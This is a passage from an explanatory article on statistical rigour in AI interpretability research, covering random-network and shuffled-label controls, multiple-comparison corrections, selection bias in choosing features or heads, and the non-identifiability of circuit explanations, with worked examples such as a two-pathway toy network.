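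The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This rule allows a direction made of 0.8 parts of the starting point and 0.6 parts of a new direction at right angles to it. The combined direction has a similarity of 0.6 with the new one, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but it can still move a long way towards one.

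The editing scores average how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact but would almost always leave the others alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a poor result. At layer 19 of the same model, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51, so it means little that the restricted ones came close.

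The tests are also noisy. Chanin ran them five times on a fixed autoencoder, changing only the random seed. For probing with one feature, two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable, and the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. Averaging three runs helps, but the fully trained autoencoders also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.026. These results are not precise enough to determine whether the frozen decoder is as good as full training at this layer or slightly worse.

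Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence from artificial data, where they knew the true features. They built activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 features, some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder all reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations well without finding most of the features that produced them.

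Their broader conclusion that current scores are not enough to validate an autoencoder's features is well supported, but the claim that random baselines "match" full training is too strong. They describe the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves, which is about right.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses random directions to test a different claim, that autoencoders find the same features each time researchers train them. With limited training, an autoencoder's reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving even though its directions were hardly more similar to another run's than random directions would be.

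### Choosing a null

These studies changed different things, and a result can pass one test and fail another. The table lists the main tests, most of which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

| What the researcher changes | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| All the network's weights | Whether training made any difference |
| The layers, but not the embeddings | Whether the layers add to what the embeddings contain |
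| One block of layers | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| The stage of training, by using an earlier copy | Whether the result appeared later in training |
| The labels, by shuffling them | Whether the activations contain any information about the property |
| The activations, by rotating them | Whether individual units matter, or only the layer as a whole |
| Part of the autoencoder | Whether its score depends on what that part learned |

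The standard permutation test shuffles the labels, which takes little compute because the network stays the same. But it would not have revealed the problem with the random BERT. Film reviews with different labels use different words, so a probe trained on the true labels would beat one trained on shuffled labels whether the network was trained or random.

Rotation is a suitable null for claims about single units, but not for the accuracy of a linear probe. It mixes the units together while preserving every distance and angle between activations. An ordinary linear probe can rotate its weights to match and do just as well, so a researcher who tested its accuracy against this null would never get a significant result. But if a researcher says that unit 447 detects cars, rotation can test whether the network's actual units are better car detectors than arbitrary mixtures of them.

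How the researcher randomises the weights also matters, because training changes their typical size as well as their pattern. In Heap's study, random models with weights of the same typical size as the trained model's resembled the trained model more than the step-0 model did, especially among the larger models. Karvonen and colleagues compared the trained model only with the step-0 model, so its lead might have been smaller over a random model with weights of matching size.

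Computing time also limits the choice. Rotating activations or randomising one block takes almost no time, and a new linear probe is quick to train. Each of Korznikov's autoencoders took about 12 hours on a powerful graphics card, so training the 20 needed for a p-value just under 0.05 would take ten days. None of the autoencoder studies used that many null networks, so although they show that the scores are close, they can't give a p-value by the formula above.

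The best control depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. Shuffled labels are enough to test whether the activations contain the coordinates of cities. Testing whether the model learned those coordinates requires a fully random network. Testing whether the model's layers work them out requires a network with random layers and the trained embeddings. The world map in Pythia-160M was only slightly better than the one from this last control.

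## Searching many components and reporting the best

A null-network test compares one score from the real network with the same score from random networks. Researchers often get that score by scoring many candidates and keeping the best. Someone who wants to make a chatbot more polite, for example, might look for a "politeness" feature to amplify. If the model has 26 layers, each with an autoencoder of 65,536 features, and the researcher tries ten strengths for each feature, there are about 17 million combinations. Researchers choose neurons, attention heads and the layers for probes in much the same way.

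A search like this can lead to two errors familiar from brain imaging. Some candidates will pass a threshold by chance, as the salmon's voxels did. And if the researcher reports the best candidate's score on the same prompts used to select it, the score will usually be too high, like the correlations in Vul's survey.

### Testing 65,536 features

Suppose the researcher tests all 65,536 features in one autoencoder for a difference between polite and rude sentences. With a threshold of 0.05, about 3,277 features would pass by chance even if none were related to politeness. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷.

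A t-test on enough sentences can give a p-value that small, but a test with 100 null networks can't give one below 1/101, or about 0.0099. Getting below the Bonferroni threshold would take more than 1.3 million null networks, each with its own autoencoder. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure wouldn't help much, because at least 12,978 features would have to beat all 100 null networks before any counted as a discovery. What to compare is also unclear, since feature 12,000 in one autoencoder has no counterpart in another.

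Comparing the real network's best feature with the best feature from each null network solves both problems, as the same approach does for voxels and clusters. The researcher records the highest score in each of the 100 null networks. If the real network's best feature scores higher than all 100 maxima, p = 0.0099. This needs no further correction, because each maximum already comes from a search through 65,536 features. Any other feature in the real network is also significant at 0.05 if no more than four of the maxima reach its score. Scores must be comparable across networks, so accuracy is a better choice than raw activation.

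The same comparison can be made with shuffled labels. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares each feature's average activation between two categories of input and reports the largest difference across all features. With the true labels, it was 31.55. Over 200 reshuffles, it averaged 1.43 and never came near 31.55. This is strong evidence that some feature tracks the categories, but not that the model learned them in training.

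Correcting for multiple tests is much easier when only a few are planned. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of ablating a chosen direction with the effects of ablating 500 random ones, which allows p-values as low as 0.002. With eight main tests, even a Bonferroni correction would raise a p-value of 0.002 to just 0.016.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately omits the correction for multiple comparisons from its grid for the random BERT, and describes the correlations as individually weak. If the grid had 120 cells, about six would be coloured by chance without a correction. A Bonferroni correction would raise the correlation needed to colour a cell from about 0.11 to about 0.20.

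Even a feature that survives correction for multiple comparisons may have little effect on the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features using a statistical test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, then switched them off. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed this, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They acknowledge choosing this example after seeing their results, but they found the same mismatch across four pairs of models and autoencoders: a feature's correlation with the output poorly predicted the effect of changing that feature.

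### How much the winner's score exaggerates

Suppose a researcher uses each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to predict a yes-or-no property of 100 prompts, and none of the heads carries any information about it. Each head is right about half the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the heads' errors are independent, the best of the 144 will be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, so it will score about 63%. On new prompts, the same head will score about 50%.

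The best head scored high by chance on the 100 prompts the researcher used, so using more prompts reduces the exaggeration. With 10,000 prompts, the best head would score only about 51.3%.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, also finds that the exaggeration is largest in small, noisy samples where the candidates are nearly tied. A candidate that is clearly better than the rest would probably have won on any set of prompts, so its score needs little correction.

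Researchers also search through methods and settings, and these searches are harder to see in a published paper. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how to count them. Four attention heads in the model Gemma 4 31B had stood out when ablated, and all four were among the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of copying. The probability of this by chance is about 0.0013. But three measures and three cut-offs could have produced a similar coincidence, and allowing for all of them raises the probability tenfold, to 0.0133.

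In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a much larger version of this exercise, using settings from published work to search GPT-2 small for the circuit that handles sentences like the one about John and Mary. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. About 48% of these circuits were mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones, so a researcher could have found settings to support whichever answer they preferred. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, and circuits of the same size agreed more often than random ones did. The study covers one model and one task.

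### Neuron 221

Labelling a neuron by the inputs that activate it most can also mislead, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They first examined neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In each of three datasets, the sentences that activated it most shared a pattern clear enough to support a confident label, but the pattern differed between datasets. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. In those from novels, a character took something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

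Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the top sets but in only 14% of the random sets, so the researchers had not simply imagined the patterns. However, the pattern changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the top sets for these, so random directions looked as meaningful as individual neurons.

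Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences that score highest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The datasets also occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences change from one dataset to the next. This problem differs from the nonindependence error because the song pattern would probably reappear in a fresh sample of Quora questions. Trying another dataset exposed the problem, which holding back half the questions would not have done.

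*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that help predict one particular token and uses varied text, with each set of top prompts coming from at least two sources. This gives some protection, but two sources is a weak requirement, since neuron 221's apparent meaning changed across three.

### What happens on new data

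Recent studies have found similar failures in features, probes and circuits. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that detect whether a model can answer a question. They searched autoencoders with about 131,000 features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for an ordinary probe.

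On other datasets the results varied widely. Several features worked well on equations with or without an unknown variable but badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The ordinary probe did badly on questions about celebrities. The same autoencoders contained better features for some of these datasets, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them, so the failure was at least partly due to the selection.

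*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains one way this can happen. If two concepts always occur together in the training data, a probe for one can score well by detecting the other. New examples from the same source won't reveal the mistake, because the concepts still occur together there. It appears only when the researcher tests combinations that the training data lacked.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, using the eight features that differed most between sentences with and without it. One of the eight responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to materials for scientific experiments. When they changed the language of the sentences, a probe that used only the most relevant feature did better than one that used all eight.

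Their main comparison also shows how to avoid rewarding a method that scored best by chance. For each of 113 datasets, they chose the best probing method on validation data and reported its score on separate test data. Adding autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. They had earlier used test scores to narrow down the autoencoder settings, but this should have favoured the autoencoders, so it doesn't weaken the negative result.

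Claims to have found features for reasoning have held up especially poorly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked features by how much more they responded to reasoning than to other text, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 set-ups. For each feature, they then took a few words or short phrases that strongly activated it and inserted them into text with no reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the set-up. Many "reasoning" features may therefore just detect words such as "wait" or "therefore".

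Ma and colleagues classified each feature by whichever way of inserting words had the strongest effect. Selecting the strongest effect probably raises the percentages somewhat. They also had a language model search for counterexamples to the remaining features, and none passed. A counterexample shows that a label is not exactly right, but not how often the feature fails to match it in ordinary text.

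More careful selection may find better features. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on chunks of text instead of single tokens. The researchers chose features on one part of the data, confirmed them on another, and fixed the cut-offs before the final test. One feature they tested was for backtracking, where a writer abandons one line of thought and tries another. After the researchers removed the telltale words, this chunk-level feature detected 66% of backtracking passages, while two token-level methods detected fewer than 5%.

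Researchers who choose between circuits by their scores can also pick the worse one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automatic search methods. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked how often it gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better score agreed with the model less often on the new prompts.

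Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since 100 prompts give an imprecise score, and the two measures are not the same. Geng and colleagues argue that the scoring is also at fault. To score a circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the network, so the circuit has to work with unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 wrong rankings. However, they chose those 100 because they were persistent, so the result doesn't show how many of the other reversals have the same cause.

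A low score on new data is evidence of poor generalisation only if the circuit worked on the original data. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), where a score of 1 means a circuit matches the full model, 17 of the 59 circuits from one search method scored below 0.3 on the version of the task used to find them. Their failures on other versions are therefore weak evidence of poor generalisation.

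### No survey like Vul's

Vul and colleagues asked brain-imaging teams which data they used to select a result and which they used to measure it. Nobody appears to have surveyed interpretability researchers in the same way. The studies above show that selection can mislead, but not how many published scores it has inflated.

The closest evidence comes from a survey of genomics research. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods to genomic data, and checked 100 of them by hand. They found that 86% of the papers used only one method, and most presented one to three successful explanations. Few included the number of other explanations the researchers had examined.

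Zhou and colleagues then tested five methods on models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. For two of the five proteins, the regions the methods highlighted rarely overlapped the true binding sites. One of these proteins had 1,808 sequences with a known site. A method that was right for only 1% of them would still supply about 18 good examples, more than enough for a typical paper.

This survey measures selective reporting, not the reuse of data, and genetics may differ from research on language models. Audits of interpretability research are much smaller. Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, examined sets of 10 and 30 papers, but checked whether they stated the assumptions behind causal claims. They chose the papers deliberately, so their counts don't estimate how common unstated assumptions are. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) covers reporting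 in only five papers.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy, as in brain imaging, is to choose the component on one set of prompts and score it on another. New prompts are often easy to write or collect, but it is harder to keep them out of the search. If a researcher sees a disappointing score, chooses a different component and tests it on the same held-out prompts, those prompts have become part of the search. At least some of the new prompts should also come from a different source, as the case of neuron 221 shows.

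Controlling the false discovery rate suits a researcher who wants a list of promising features and can tolerate some false positives. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* instead used Holm's method, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, on 24,576 features. The researchers planned to read the description of every significant feature, so they preferred a shorter, more reliable list.

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) applied false discovery control to the parts of an input. The test replaces part of a photograph with generated background and checks whether the model's prediction changes more than expected. In a photograph of two impala, a popular method called LIME highlighted the one on the left. Replacing that animal lowered the probability of "impala" by only 0.006, but replacing the one on the right lowered it from 0.904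 to 0.307.

The full version of this test may require thousands of generated images for each part, which Burns and colleagues considered impractical for large models. Their faster version needs one image per part, but its guarantee holds only if the parts are independent.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested features for sentiment with "knockoffs". A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but was made without looking at the labels. A classifier receives both, and each feature's score *W* is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. If a feature adds nothing, *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive ones are false:

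estimated false share = (1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*)

The procedure chooses the lowest cut-off *t* that keeps this share within the target. With a target of 10%, Enkhbayar kept 129 of 512 features, so at most 11 can have had scores of −*t* or lower.

Enkhbayar had to reduce 32,768 features to the 512 most active before starting, which may have removed rare but important ones. The knockoffs also depend on activations following a bell curve, which is a poor description of features that are usually zero. Enkhbayar also overstates the result by calling the other 75% noise, since a feature can go unselected because the evidence is weak or because another feature carries the same information.

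Selective inference lets researchers use the same data to choose a feature and to test it, by adjusting the p-value for the selection. Suppose a researcher tests a feature only if its standardised score is above 2, and it scores 2.5. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.0062. But a feature with no effect has only a 0.0228 chance of scoring above 2, so the adjusted p-value is 0.0062/0.0228, or about 0.27, which is weak evidence of an effect.

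Researchers can do selective inference on deep learning models with software such as *si4onnx* (2025). *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) applies the method to saliency maps. But selective inference requires an exact rule for the selection and a model of the noise, and a researcher who scrolled through features until one looked interesting doesn't have either.

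Researchers who explain a feature with examples can show randomly chosen inputs beside the ones that activate it most. If a feature's label is "politeness", readers should see some of its weaker activations and some polite sentences that don't activate it. This requires little except extra space, and it often makes the feature look less tidy.

Random directions provide a similar check on a whole search. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) counts the features that match a broad category of objects almost perfectly. It reports 479 among 491,520 autoencoder features and 6 among the same number of random directions. Chance matches of this kind would therefore account for only about 1% of the 479, so a very large search can still produce mostly sound results.

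### Searching without a hypothesis

Researchers often don't know what they are looking for, and requiring them to name the feature in advance would stop much useful work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory research from its framework because exploration is meant to generate hypotheses. Bolukbasi and colleagues discovered the BERT illusion through exploration. They first found clear meanings for many neurons in a single dataset, then noticed the problem when they tried to confirm those meanings in another.

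Exploration is legitimate if the paper labels it and reports how much the researchers searched. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of models of gene activity, separates 58 descriptive analyses from 95 confirmatory tests, so readers can treat the descriptive results as leads. Of the confirmatory tests, 63 remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

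A paper may label its best head an exploratory finding and still report an inflated accuracy, such as 63% for a head that performs at chance. Before anyone relies on that figure, the researchers need to score the same head on new prompts.

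## When several incompatible explanations fit the same network

Scoring an attention head on new prompts shows whether the search inflated its accuracy, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the network's behaviour equally well on every prompt. Similarly, if you know only that two numbers add up to 10, they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and measuring the sum more precisely won't settle which. Statisticians say that the two numbers are not identifiable from their sum.

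*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations of networks. An explanation is identifiable if it has the lowest average error on the chosen questions and any explanation that ties with it differs only in ways researchers have agreed to ignore. Whether this holds depends on the network, but also on the questions, the kinds of explanation researchers allow and how they measure error.

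If two explanations fit a network equally well on every question, corrected thresholds, fresh data and null networks can't separate them. Collecting more data would only confirm more precisely that they fit equally well.

### Two sources of ambiguity

Underspecification means that many models fit the same observations. For example, if every favourable review in a dataset is also long, a probe could be detecting either property. This problem mainly affects methods that predict from observations, such as probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. The usual remedy is to restrict the explanations allowed, such as by limiting a probe's complexity.

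A behaviour is overdetermined when a network has several pathways that can each produce it alone. Similarly, a room with two lamps stays lit when someone switches off either one, and a careless experimenter might conclude that neither lamp lights the room. Overdetermination mainly affects causal methods such as ablation and circuit discovery. In language models, other components sometimes compensate for an ablated one, which researchers call the hydra effect. The remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

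### A network with two pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of overdetermination. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either unit alone would be enough to produce it.

There are four possible circuits: neither unit, A alone, B alone, or both. To test a circuit by ablation, a researcher sets every unit outside it to 0 and compares the output with the full network's. With A alone, B is 0 and the output equals A, which equals X, so the output always matches the full network's. The same is true of B alone, and the circuit with both units leaves the network unchanged. These three circuits pass the test, and only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

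Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units, but leaves the one with only A and the one with only B. Simplicity gives no reason to prefer either, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

The researcher can also set single units to fixed values. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1. In the circuit with B alone, A is already switched off, so setting it has no effect and the circuit wrongly predicts 0.

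| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every column. The preference for small circuits had thrown out the one complete description.

As long as some candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. But this example is easy because the researcher knows where the pathways are. In a large network, a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

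### Counting every explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to state which logic gates (such as AND and OR) the network uses and where they are.

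In one search, the researchers first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The other search started with two algorithms, each a sequence of gates that computes XOR. The researchers looked for groups of units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each placement by replacing those units' activations with the ones from another input. If the placement is right, the network's output should change as the algorithm's output would after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result. The researchers found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each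 algorithm.

They then repeated both searches on networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. These medians exclude networks where they found no explanations. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

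These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. XOR is also an unusually weak constraint, since it has only four distinct inputs apart from the noise the researchers added. When they trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no significant further drop after four gates. This gives some hope that language models, which do many things with the same components, have fewer valid explanations, but nobody has shown that the number falls to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

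### Matching algorithms to random networks

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as interventions on corresponding parts of the network. In larger networks, a variable rarely has its own group of units, so researchers train an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between inputs and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear and amounts to a rotation.

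Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the method reveals nothing about the network if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under their assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task perfectly matches any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that the activations never lose information about the input, and that some setting of each layer can produce any given output. A sufficiently flexible map then carries out the algorithm itself, because it can recover the inputs involved and set activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

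Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. The experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. On test sentences, a complex map matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

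However, the complex map failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in its training data. On another task, one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried never scored much above 50%, whichever map they used. They think their map was too small for that algorithm. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can train it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

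### Circuits that change with the data and settings

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can repeat a circuit search and see whether it finds the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

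Redrawing the prompts at random from the same dataset produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of 20 connections each with that overlap would share about 14. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. One task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1673 to the year 16" with a later year. For one of the Llama models, six of seven combinations of settings produced circuits with almost the same error, giving a different answer from the full model on 19–20% of prompts. But one of these circuits had 10 connections and another had 28, and the two shared only three.

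Non-identifiability would explain why such different circuits scored equally. The same model's circuits for the other two tasks are much weaker evidence. They disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are bad explanations, and differences between bad explanations don't show that several good ones exist.

Méloux and colleagues also caution that noise can make circuits unstable. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was about half the average effect. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. More prompts or a better approximation could reduce this instability, but they could not reduce non-identifiability.

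A task may also involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* divided tasks into variants and searched for a circuit for each. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Circuits for two variants of a task could differ and both be right, although some circuits in the study worked poorly even on their own variant.

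A high overlap also doesn't prove that researchers have found a task's mechanism. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily when they were made of whole components. With one search method, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models had an overlap of at least 0.62, and the circuit for Boolean logic was identical to the circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary. Circuits made of individual neurons barely overlapped, except for one pair of related tasks. Finding the same large components twice may therefore show only that they matter to almost everything the model does.

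*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that very different circuits can be equally accurate if two sets of connections with little overlap make nearly the same contribution to the output. The proof assumes this redundancy, so it doesn't show how often real models have it.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether six known circuits had the properties that researchers hope for. Two were synthetic. Researchers had compiled a program into a network's weights, so they knew the correct circuit. The other four came from trained models and were for the John-and-Mary task, the later-year task, induction (continuing a repeated sequence), and docstring (predicting the next variable name in a description of a Python function).

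There were three strict tests:

- Equivalence compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. If they are equally good, each should do better about half the time. The circuit fails if there is significant evidence that its share of wins is outside 40–60%.
- Independence removes the circuit and scores what remains of the model. The circuit fails if those scores are still related to the full model's, since the rest of the model must then contain information about the task.
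- Minimality removes one of the circuit's connections at a time. The circuit fails if removing any of them matters no more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random. This test uses a Bonferroni correction, because it covers many connections.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
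| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a bad circuit, so passing is weaker evidence than it looks.

They also ran two looser tests that compared each circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of the random circuits. The John-and-Mary and later-year circuits passed even against random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model. A circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, and all but the docstring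 circuit passed when the random circuits came from anywhere in the model.

The circuits therefore captured something real, but did not fully meet the strict tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the later-year circuit, and a fifth of those in the John-and-Mary circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model. For both circuits, removing the entire model sometimes did less damage than removing the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, but not when they set activations to zero. The damage from an ablation is therefore an unreliable measure of a circuit's quality.

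None of the five tests checks whether a different circuit would do just as well. The strict tests can also conflict when a network has redundant pathways. In the network with units A and B, the circuit with A alone fails independence, because B still produces the full output after A is removed. The circuit with both units isn't minimal, because removing either one leaves the output unchanged. A published circuit may therefore fail because the model is redundant, even if the researchers made no mistake.

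In a later paper, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues require an explanation to match the network at each step as well as in its final output. They check that each step of the explanation gives the same intermediate result as the network, then replace the network's step with the explanation's and check that the final output stays the same. They run both checks on single steps and on everything up to a given step, because errors accumulate. If an explanation has ten steps, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time.

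Palumbo and colleagues applied these checks to two small models. One adds numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and the other decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses can be true. They concluded that the second model first reads the formula's clauses and then tries combinations of true and false values. The checks cover more than interchange intervention accuracy, which compares only outputs, so they should rule out more explanations. But Palumbo and colleagues describe them as necessary and perhaps not sufficient, and passing them doesn't prove that an explanation is unique.

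### Does one explanation have to be right?

Defenders of causal abstraction can respond to the random-network results by limiting the complexity of the alignment map. Philosophers have faced a similar problem since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They report that a rotation was enough to reveal the expected algorithm in a network trained to compare pairs of objects. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, although small recurrent networks store some information non-linearly.

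Linear maps are therefore a sensible default, but they could miss something. Sutter and colleagues object that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a better match. Their test with new names suggests that rejecting maps that fail on new kinds of input would partly solve this. But even a strict limit on maps wouldn't make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for variables in groups of units, with no trained map, and still found 159 placements. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the alignment between a given network and a given algorithm isn't unique.

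Others would choose the simplest explanation, or the one that does best on a wider list of explanatory virtues. Geiger and colleagues offer a good reason to value simplicity. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm on every input except one. A more complicated algorithm with a built-in exception would match the network perfectly, but the simple one lets researchers describe the exception as an error, and may better predict the network's overall behaviour. Simplicity is a less convincing reason to choose one circuit over an entirely different one that merely has an extra unit. In the two-pathway network, it gives no reason to prefer A or B, and it rules out the circuit with both.

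Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can tell which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realists have even more reason to care about identifiability, because the evidence has to single out the true algorithm. The two-pathway example gives realists some support, since one circuit did describe the network completely and researchers could find it with better interventions. But more experiments may not always narrow the explanations to one. For example, physicists can describe classical mechanics with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian equations, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

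Pragmatists say that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control. This view came up in a dispute over interventions. Makelov and colleagues argued that interventions can mislead by activating a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the resulting explanation still let researchers predict and change the network's behaviour.

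Whether that is enough depends on what someone wants to do. Either one-unit circuit can be used to predict the two-pathway network's output from its input. But if an engineer relies on the circuit with A alone and switches off A to stop the behaviour, B will still produce it.

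## How to test and report a claim about a model's internals

If the researchers had reported both one-unit circuits, the engineer would have known that switching off A might not be enough. Brain-imaging researchers also had to change what they reported after the three critiques, and interpretability researchers can learn from their experience.

### What brain imaging changed

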